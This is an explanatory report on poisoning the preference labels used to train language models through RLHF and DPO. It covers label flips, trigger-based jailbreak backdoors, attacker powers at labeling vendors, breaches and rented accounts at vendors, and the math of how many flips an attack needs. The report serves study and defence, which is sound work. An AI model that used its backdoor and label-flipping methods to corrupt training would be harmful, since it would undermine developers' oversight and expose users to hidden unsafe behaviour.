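# Poisoned preference labels from compromised annotators and labeling vendors

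## How preference labels train a model and what an attacker can change

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the human judgments that companies use to train AI language models. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent, but not safe or especially helpful, so developers then train it on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. The people paid to do this, called annotators, often work for labeling vendors, which recruit and manage them and deliver their labels to the developer.

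Leading developers still buy preference labels from outside workers. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Developers often see little more than the finished labels, and *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's owner usually lacks the full history of its preference data. A dishonest annotator, or an intruder at the vendor, can change some of the judgments before they reach the developer.

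### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. The dataset is a good example because it is public and several of the poisoning experiments reuse it.

An annotator typed a message to the model, such as a question about how to get onto a neighbor's wifi without the password. The annotator then saw two answers; A might refuse and B might give steps. The annotator picked one, indicated how strong the preference was, and continued the conversation, which typically produced about four such choices. Bai and colleagues discarded the choices with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Each remaining choice became a preference comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label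 that names the better one.

In the safety part of the collection, annotators had instructions to pick the *more harmful* answer, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to treat the other answer as the preferred one. Whether a label marks the better or the worse answer is a convention in a file, and anyone who can edit the file can reverse it.

The comparison next goes to a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

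P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives A an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the dataset come out as probable as possible. If w is the answer that the label favors and l is the other one, the loss for a single comparison is

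loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))) ]

and training minimizes the average of this over the whole dataset. The loss is close to zero when the favored answer already scores much higher, and it grows when the other answer does.

In a label flip, an attacker marks the worse of two existing answers as the better. Suppose the reward model already scores the wifi refusal 2 points above the wifi steps. An honest label on that pair has a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the scores, while the flipped label has a loss of 2.13. A comparison's pull on the score gap is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.12 for the honest label and 0.88 for the flipped one. At this gap, one false label therefore pulls about seven times as hard as one true label. The training rule is meant to work this way because surprising labels carry more information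 than expected ones, but it cannot detect that this label is false.

In the final stage of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the language model writes new answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Most of the poisoning experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm. A penalty weighted by β keeps the model close to its starting point, which is normally a model that has just been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate good example answers.

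No annotator reads the answers the model generates during reinforcement learning. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that an attacker therefore can't write or mislabel these answers. The attacker can influence this stage only through their earlier prompts, if the developer reuses them, and through any damage already done to the reward model. Rando and Tramèr therefore expected RLHF to be harder to poison than plain imitation training.

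Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the middle step. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as RLHF, high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and note that its best solution has a known form. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving this for r gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so that awkward term cancels as soon as one takes the gap between them. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

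loss = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the favored answer for prompt x, and π_ref is the same quantity for the starting model. Each ratio measures how much more likely training has made an answer than it was at the outset. The loss falls when the favored answer gains more than the other. The language model has taken over the job of the reward model, and a label acts directly on the probabilities of two particular texts. A flip does too, and as in the reward model it weighs more the more it contradicts what the model has learned.

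Some training uses no preference labels. When a program can check an answer, as with arithmetic, the developer can reward correct answers by rule. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats one such method as essentially immune to preference poisoning because it uses no outside labels. But rules can check only part of what a chatbot does. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity or pace no rule can verify. They responded by collecting over 40,000 more human comparisons.

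### What each attacker controls

The 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, separates control over training data (the power to insert or modify samples) from control over labels. Preference data needs a finer division because a comparison has more parts than an ordinary labeled example and more people handle it.

The weakest attacker controls only the labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies this case, in which the attacker can flip labels but cannot change the prompts or answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) calls it practically plausible. Flipping labels leaves the dataset's size and text unchanged, but a label-only attacker cannot insert a secret word into a prompt.

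Rando and Tramèr's attacker also writes the prompt, as Bai and colleagues' annotators did, and can include any string of characters in it. The model still writes the two answers, so the attacker can only choose between them and favors the worse one.

Some annotators also write the answers. A leaked document from the labeling vendor Surge AI listed the websites that workers on a Claude project could use for both prompts and answers, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Writing answers gives an attacker more power than labeling alone. In one of Fu and colleagues' attacks, the attacker lightly edits the better answer so that it mentions a particular company or politician, and leaves the label unchanged. The label may still be correct, so a reviewer who checks only whether the favored answer is better would miss the attack.

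An attacker might also control which annotators see which item. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, then averaged the three judgments that agreed most. This rule discards a single false judgment among five as an outlier, but if three of the five annotators lie in the same way, it keeps their judgments and discards the two honest ones. The protection therefore depends on nobody being able to assign several accomplices to the same item. A single annotator could also, less conspicuously, remove a whole comparison by judging that "neither response is valid". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion.

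Anyone who holds the delivered file can do all of this after the checks are over. For the dataset in *HelpSteer* (2023), the vendor Scale AI wrote about half the prompts and had at least two human reviewers check each annotation before delivery. Those reviews protect against careless annotators, but they also give at least two more people access to each annotation.

The table matches these powers to four kinds of attacker. It describes common arrangements, and a particular project may differ.

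| Attacker | Labels | Prompts | Answers | Who sees which item | Delivered file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Own items | If the job includes writing them | If the job includes writing them | No | No |
| Vendor's manager | Through instructions and review | If the vendor supplies them | If the vendor supplies them | Yes | Usually |
| Intruder in the vendor's systems | Any stored label, with write access | Any stored prompt | Any stored answer | If the break-in reaches the task system | Yes, with write access |
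| Chatbot user | Votes on own chats | Own chats | Only by coaxing the model | No | No |

What an intruder can do depends on how much access they gain. A stolen annotator login lets them do only what that annotator could, while write access to storage can let them change more than any manager could, possibly including the logs that show who labeled what.

A chatbot user can try to poison preference labels without access to a vendor. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, consider a user who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. This user doesn't write the answers used in training, but can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then vote for the false one when it appears. Whether this affects a given model depends on how its developer uses votes. Anthropic (2026) states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include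 user data from feedback or bug reports, and that it filters its data. These statements leave open whether votes become preference labels.

### A hidden trigger or a general shift

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a secret word. In an experiment, Rando and Tramèr planted a universal jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request when the prompt contains the trigger. An attacker may instead want to change what the model says to everybody, for instance so that it praises a product or repeats a false claim. Fendley and colleagues classify this as an attack with an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

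The access an attacker needs depends on their aim. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of data both during training and during use, because the attacker must put the trigger in the training data and later in a live prompt. The second step is easy for a jailbreak, since the attacker writes the prompt. An attacker who wants a general shift in the model's behavior needs no further access after poisoning the labels.

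They also differ in how much honest labels counteract them, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea why. If a share p of the labels on some kind of pair favors answer A, the score gap that minimizes the loss is log(p/(1 − p)), so A scores higher as long as p is above one half. To shift behavior on ordinary prompts, the attacker has to outvote the honest annotators who labeled similar prompts, or else find a subject where honest labels are scarce or evenly split. Hillel and colleagues' simplest case uses such a subject, an invented animal that appears in no honest annotator's labels. A secret trigger appears only in the attacker's comparisons, so the attacker supplies every label on triggered prompts and has no one to outvote. This account is too simple, because a reward model generalizes from ordinary prompts to triggered ones and has to learn the trigger as an exception, but it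 explains how a small share of the data could plant a backdoor while leaving behavior elsewhere almost unchanged.

Some attacks fall between the two. In *GREAT* (2025), the attacker is again an annotator, but the trigger is a natural pattern, a violent request in an angry tone. Any user who writes such a request sets off the harmful behavior without needing to know a secret phrase, and other users don't see it.

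### Poison, error and honest disagreement

Even without an attacker, a preference dataset contains many labels that look wrong. Bai and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists hard items, too few experts, and systematic differences between annotators as the ordinary causes.

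Random labeling errors and deliberate poisoning affect a model differently, even when they corrupt the same number of labels. Random errors fall on both sides. If 90% of honest labels favor A and a tenth of all labels then flip at random, 82% still favor A, which is a smaller majority but the same preference. An attacker chooses which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) distinguish noise, which comes from mistakes and limited knowledge, from an attacker's strategic flips, which are meant to steer the model toward a chosen target. They add that existing work on robust preference training mostly addresses random noise or shifts in preferences, so a method's success there is weak evidence that it will work against an adversary.

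Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because it too can lean in one direction. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators managed by Scale AI mostly rated one answer clearly better than the other, while ratings from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around a tie. The vendors may have trained people differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts, and neither explanation involves lying. When three annotators' ratings were not within two points of each other, Wang and colleagues dropped the item and attributed the disagreement to a subjective task or an overlooked consideration. That is surely right most of the time, but clumsy poisoning would look the same to them.

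A single record cannot show whether someone deliberately falsified the label. When two answers are close in quality, a flipped label and a sincere minority opinion look identical in the data. Any evidence of intent lies in a pattern across many records, such as false labels that all come from one account or all accompany the same odd phrase.

Harmful content does not by itself show that a comparison is poisoned, because ordinary preference data contains it too. Developers pay people to make dangerous requests so that a model can learn from the resulting comparisons to refuse them. The instructions in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) told workers to "make the AI behave badly". In Bai and colleagues' base dataset, 42,000 of about 86,000 comparisons came from attempts of this kind. Rando and Tramèr conclude that looking for harmful prompts or answers is not enough to detect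 their attack.

Even a harmful answer with the winning label is weak evidence of poisoning, because annotators may have had to choose between two bad answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a manual check of answers that annotators in the same dataset had preferred as more harmless. Some of them answered the dangerous question outright or voiced harmful opinions about minority groups. A request for bomb-making instructions would be more suspicious in a dataset like Wang and colleagues', which screened out unsafe prompts and answers from the start.

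### Why a study must report both rate and count

The poisoning rate is the share of comparisons in the training set that the attacker controls, and the absolute count is the number of those comparisons. Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used 212 comparisons, 0.5% of their training data. Hillel and colleagues poisoned about 200 examples, 10% of their 2,000. The second attack's poisoning rate was twenty times higher, though the counts were nearly equal.

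The poisoning rate also depends on the denominator. Rando and Tramèr divided by the harmlessness comparisons alone, about 42,500. If they had also trained on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the base dataset, the same 212 poisoned comparisons would have been about 0.25% of the total. Yang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating the attacker's budget as at most K flips out of N comparisons.

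The evidence is mixed on whether poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples or on their proportion of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of malicious examples in a training corpus determines whether poisoning works, and the proportion does not. If this holds for preference data, a bigger dataset offers no protection. Rando and Tramèr's experiments suggest that the proportion matters. Two passes of PPO over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, although the model had processed more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, so this is weak evidence that the proportion is what matters.

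The count measures how much labeling an attacker has to do or falsify, while the rate is the chance that a randomly inspected comparison is bad.

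## What is known about labeling vendors and their workforce

Whether anyone could get a few hundred false comparisons into a training set depends on who does the labeling and who handles the labels afterward. Most public information about this comes from journalists, leaked documents, lawsuits and the vendors' own statements. These sources rarely cover preference comparisons alone, because the same workers also write prompts, grade answers against checklists and correct errors.

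### How a developer buys labels

Scale AI, one of the biggest labeling vendors, runs a platform called Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts, rank answers and do similar tasks. That figure comes from *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, which the Austrian privacy group noyb published on October 27, 2026. noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic as Scale's best-known customers, though some may no longer be customers. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Within weeks, Google and Microsoft were reportedly pulling back from Scale, and OpenAI had already been phasing out its work with the company for months (Ticong, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, 2025).

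Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Its customers in July 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

A developer may use several vendors at once. Smith (2025) reported that Meta has hired reviewers through Outlier and Alignerr. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian investigation reporting that Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic and Accenture, and used to buy it from Appen. Splitting the work limits how much of a developer's data one vendor can corrupt. But the big vendors also serve competing developers, so an intruder at one vendor might reach the training data of several models.

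*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, is the most detailed recent account of the work. It describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. Picking tasks gives a dishonest annotator only a little control over where false ratings land, because contractors don't see the prompt until they have chosen a task.

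Several companies can stand between OpenAI and a rater. Mercor supplies some of the reviewers, and another firm, Crossing Hurdles, has recruited for Project Lily, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom review the work of others. At Handshake, another vendor, two sets of reviewers check material before OpenAI reviews it.

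Even a reviewer who can only accept or reject labels can skew a dataset by rejecting honest labels on a chosen subject and accepting false ones.

Recruitment is open and mostly automatic. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, saw a LinkedIn post in spring 2024 and began rating chatbot answers on Outlier, usually in half-hour blocks, according to Nieman Lab. To open an account, a worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a link, and supplies identity and tax information, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. The worker can start once the platform has verified the account. Payment usually goes through PayPal.

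### Pay, time and unclear rules

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a Communications Workers of America union at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for this time.

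Other findings relate more directly to label quality. Some employers give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given estimates felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. The study also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their work.

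The exact percentages deserve some caution because the sample is small, the organizations behind the survey campaign for these workers, and the respondents do many kinds of data work, including rating search results. Accounts from Outlier workers also vary considerably. Partika, who called the income "incredibly helpful", earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers who counted unpaid training and meetings put their real rate at around $4 or $5 an hour.

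The median respondent earned about $435 a week, which suggests that a bribe would not have to be large, though none of this evidence shows that badly paid people falsify labels. People who label in a hurry and without training also make honest mistakes, which make deliberate ones harder to detect.

### Spam, rented accounts and chatbot answers

Some workers submit false work, nearly always for money. One of the worst reported cases is a Scale AI program for Google called Bulba Experts. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained in 2025. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, wrong information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified degrees, and that the team that assigned contributors to projects once sent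 over 800 people who spammed every task. Some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale disputes the story. A spokesperson said Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery, but former contractors said catching all of it was almost impossible. Workers certainly submitted false material, but it is unresolved whether any of it reached Google's models. The spammers were also not trying to teach a model anything. Their gibberish was random and much easier to notice than one false label among fifty careful ones.

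Rented accounts are a more serious problem for preventing poisoning. Outlier pays more for work done from rich countries, which has created a black market in accounts registered there. AlgorithmWatch's reporters went into the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade them. A man using a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the name of a Spaniard the reporters had made up, and said he prepared ten false accounts a day. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from a private home and is harder to detect than a VPN. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. They also paid $100 for a finished account but never received it.

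The reporters did not get a working false account, and a scammer's boast about ten a day is poor evidence. They got better evidence from a second test, in which they advertised for people to work on someone else's account for 40% of the earnings. One man from Kenya showed them a Canadian account he had worked on the week before. Another sent images from an Italian account with dates and project names. A third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If he was telling the truth, he had managed to collect 40 accounts, and Outlier's fraud detection seems to work at least some of the time.

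The larger danger is one person with many accounts, who could defeat an averaging rule like the one in HelpSteer3 alone if the platform happened to give enough of those accounts the same item. AlgorithmWatch found people who wanted western wages, but no sign that anyone was using the accounts to influence a model.

Annotators who paste in chatbot answers also weaken independence. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal rules that forbid them to use AI. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for it. One said it happened "all the time", and another shared what looked like their own termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told 404 Media that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

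If annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better, the labels record the chatbot's preferences. Ten annotators who consult the same chatbot may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like evidence of quality. Chatbot use is hard to detect. Landymore reports that supervisors at Scale were advised to use ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. The OpenAI project's rules ban such detectors as unreliable, and reviewers are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead, such as repetitive wording or very fast work. Those clues come from written comments and timing, so an annotator who copies only the chatbot's choice of answer leaves much less evidence.

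### Exposed files and the Mercor breach

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Ticong's summary of that report describes 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. They included at least seven confidential manuals on improving Google's chatbot, a set of 700 prompts for an xAI project, and spreadsheets that marked named contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Outsiders could edit some of the files. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

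Outsiders could edit the documents as well as read them, which is unusual. Ticong does not report that Business Insider found finished preference labels in the documents, and mentions no tampering. But an edited instruction manual could have changed labels indirectly, because honest annotators would have followed it. Someone could also have marked a careful worker as a cheat. After changes like these, each label would still look sincere, because the person who entered it was sincere.

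The 2026 breach at Mercor was a much bigger and more ordinary theft. On March 27, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and keys, including those for databases and cloud storage, from any computer that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

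Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The stolen material may also have revealed how several developers choose and label their data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

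Both accounts describe hackers reading and copying data, and neither mentions altered labels. The hackers may still have been able to alter labels, because some database passwords allow writing as well as reading, and Mercor has not said publicly which kind it lost. An extortion gang has little reason to change labels quietly, because it makes its money by announcing what it took. A government or a competitor with the same passwords might have behaved differently.

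The theft could also help with a later attack. Someone who knows a developer's labeling rules can write false labels that appear to follow those rules. Sellers of false accounts need identity documents, and could use the stolen ones.

### What identity checks can and cannot do

Stricter identity checks are the obvious answer to rented accounts, and Outlier uses them. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints about Outlier under European data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb says that Scale AI collects huge amounts of personal data and makes workers go through "an invasive biometric verification" before they can earn money. It argues that this violates the workers' fundamental right to data protection.

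Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays further details from Reuters, which saw the complaints. Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to the company Persona, and the complaints allege that these checks recur without explanation. They also allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that it could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from one of the resulting files.

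*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had made no finding by early November.

Repeating identity checks serves a security purpose. A single check at sign-up proves only that the account's owner exists. It cannot detect the owner later giving the password to someone in another country, which is how the rentals in AlgorithmWatch's investigation worked. A later face check might detect this, and so might monitoring, since a change in typing rhythm can suggest that a different person has taken over. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" against fraud. Some of the tracking that noyb objects to may serve this purpose, though that would not make it lawful.

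Even a perfect identity check would not stop a dishonest manager, or an annotator who signs up under a real name, passes every test and deliberately mislabels some of the data. People who rent out their accounts can also take the face check themselves and then hand the account back to the renter, unless the platform checks often or without warning.

Attackers can also steal the data that vendors collect about their workers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the Mercor breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and counts at least seven class-action suits by late April. One suit alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor says it strongly disputes the claims.

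To prevent poisoning, it is useful to know that different accounts belong to different people. A vendor can establish much of this with occasional face checks and then delete the images. Recording every keystroke adds less protection and intrudes more on workers' privacy, so it is harder to justify. Testing the labels themselves would help most against a dishonest annotator, and it requires no biometric data.

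### What official guidance covers

Governments have recognized data poisoning as a risk, but they have written more about data files than about the people who produce the data. NIST's 2025 taxonomy treats the poisoning of generative models as a supply-chain attack. Much of its discussion concerns text and images that developers collect from the web, where an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its content. One remedy it describes is for a dataset's publisher to issue a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data, so that anyone who downloads the data can detect changes.

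In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They name the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of the main risks. They advise organizations to record where data came from, verify it with hashes, control who has access, and have people digitally sign the changes they make.

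This advice would do a lot to protect preference labels from an intruder. If a vendor signs each batch when the annotator finishes it, anyone who later edits the stored file will invalidate the signature. A provenance record would also help trace a bad label to the account that entered it. But the advice does nothing about a label that was false from the start, because the vendor signs it with the rest of the batch. And if the annotator was using a rented account, the provenance record will identify the wrong person.

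### Whether a real attack is on record

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning the preference labels of a deployed model. The closest is a claim in Cox's September report on people fired for using AI. An anonymous contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention.

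If the contractor told the truth, this was deliberate label flipping on a commercial project. But Cox names no affected model, and the contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. The contractor was probably right, having mixed the sabotage with random clicking and not aimed for any particular model behavior. Still, the claim suggests that some annotators have motives other than money and can keep getting work.

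The lack of a confirmed attack is weak evidence that none has happened, because most attacks would probably not come to light. False labels can pass for sincere opinions, and a backdoor does not show until somebody uses the trigger. Reviewers at the vendors look mainly for spam and AI-written text. A developer that found an attack would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and workers are often not free to say what they know. Cox's sources did not have permission to talk to the press, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain of restrictive nondisclosure agreements.

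Under these conditions, the absence of publicly known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack has already happened, and that one attack in ten would become public. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 18%. Both inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as most attacks would stay hidden.

The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. If poisoned labels had made a popular chatbot praise one company in every other answer, users would have noticed, even if nobody could trace the cause. Real attacks may also be rare because people who want a chatbot's help with something harmful can try to talk it past its safeguards, which is easier than working for a vendor for months and hoping that the labels affect the finished model. This argument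 applies less to a government or company that wants to change what a model tells everyone, because a clever prompt affects only one conversation.

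## What theory says about the number of labels an attacker must flip

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, each between a safe answer and a harmful one, and honest annotators preferred the safe answer in 700 of them. A reward model that fits these labels as well as possible scores the safe answer higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. To make the two answers tie, an attacker must flip 200 of the 700 labels, or 20% of the dataset, which leaves 500 on each side. Reversing the preference, so that the harmful answer leads by 0.85 points, takes 400 flips, or 40% of the dataset.

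Each flip changes the margin by two votes, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. An attacker who can only add comparisons therefore needs more of them than an attacker who can flip labels. A tie takes 400 added comparisons, and a full reversal takes about 1,333, which is more than the dataset originally held.

In this example the attacker must flip a fixed share of the labels, so twice as many honest comparisons would require twice as many flips. That share depends on how one-sided the honest labels are. If annotators had split 505 to 495, five flips would produce a tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found extreme cases of this sensitivity in leaderboards that rank chatbots by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence,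 could change the top-ranked model on the site Chatbot Arena. That would be one or two votes in a set of 50,000. Rankings were more fragile when the scores were close. Their percentage doesn't carry over to reward models, because they removed votes instead of flipping them, and a leaderboard has one score per chatbot while a reward model has to score any answer. The number of flips needed would still depend on the margin.

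### Why a trigger changes the arithmetic

Now suppose the attacker can write prompts, puts a secret word in a few of them, and always marks the harmful answer to those prompts as better. Let the safe answer's lead on a prompt with the secret word be 0.85 + w, where w is the word's effect. Training often includes a small penalty on large weights, here (λ/2)w². Each of the attacker's comparisons pushes w down with a force equal to the probability the model still gives the safe answer, and the penalty pushes w back toward zero with a force of λ|w|. The two answers tie at w = −0.85, where that probability is one half, so n comparisons balance the penalty when n/2 = 0.85λ, or n = 1.7λ. If λ is 1, two comparisons are enough to make the harmful answer win.

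The 1,000 honest comparisons do not affect that result, because none of them contains the secret word. With ten times as many, split in the same ratio, the attacker would still need two poisoned comparisons. This holds when the developer sums the loss over the dataset. If the developer averages the loss instead and keeps the same penalty, each comparison has less effect as the dataset grows, and the number the attacker needs grows in proportion. Even in this simple model, the choice of loss can decide whether the count or the share of poisoned comparisons matters.

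The example also gives the model a weight for the secret word from the start, but a real reward model must first learn that the word matters. Until it does, the attacker's comparisons look like errors on ordinary prompts, and two more votes for the harmful answer lower the lead of 0.85 by less than 0.01.

### What one flip does to training

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, which Yang, Xu and Lai published at ICML in 2026, gives a more general account of label flips in DPO. It assumes a log-linear model, which represents each pair of prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector ψ, whose norm is at most 1. Training adjusts only the vector θ, which holds one weight per feature, and the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ). This resembles a language model in which every layer except the last is frozen.

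For one comparison, let Δψ be the features of the favored answer minus those of the other, and let z = βΔψ·(θ − θ_ref), where θ_ref is the starting point. The DPO loss is then log(1 + exp(−z)). Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

with the honest label: −β σ(−z) Δψ

with the flipped label: +β σ(z) Δψ

and since σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1, the difference between the two is simply βΔψ. The weights θ have dropped out. In the earlier example about the neighbor's wifi, the honest label pulled with a weight of 0.12 and the flipped label pulled the other way with a weight of 0.88, a total change of 1. At a different score gap the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6, and the total would still be 1.

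A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, and anyone who knows the features can compute that vector in advance. Yang and colleagues later used this property to build defenses. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β.

### The lower bound

The attacker picks target weights θ† that would make the model behave as they want. With a small penalty for moving away from the starting weights, the loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero. The gradient g of the honest dataset's loss at θ† measures how strongly honest training would push the model away from the target. It is zero only if honest training would end at θ† anyway.

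To make the target the new minimum, the attacker's flips must cancel g, so their shifts have to add up to −g. A sum of k vectors, each at most 2β long, is at most 2βk long. Hence

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 50, each flip moves the gradient by at most 0.2, and the attacker needs at least 50/0.2 = 250 flips. An attacker who accepts a near miss, with a leftover gradient of length ε, needs at least (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β). A leftover of 10 lowers the minimum to 200.

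The bound matches the opening example. If a single feature separates safe answers from harmful ones as widely as possible, and the penalty is negligible, the formula gives exactly 200 flips for a tie and 400 for a reversal.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. The loss in this analysis is a sum over comparisons, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles g and therefore the bound. A small β weakens each flip, but the honest comparisons' contribution to g contains the same factor β, so much of the apparent protection cancels out.

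### Which labels to flip

The bound uses only the lengths of the shifts, but their directions also matter. In the opening example, every flip pushes the same way. In a real dataset, one flip might make the model more willing to discuss weapons and another might make it more polite, so the attacker has to find a set of flips whose side effects cancel. The true minimum can be far above 250, and for some targets no set of flips works.

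Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even with a single feature, the attacker must pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total, a classic hard problem called subset sum. Fifty comparisons have about a quadrillion possible subsets.

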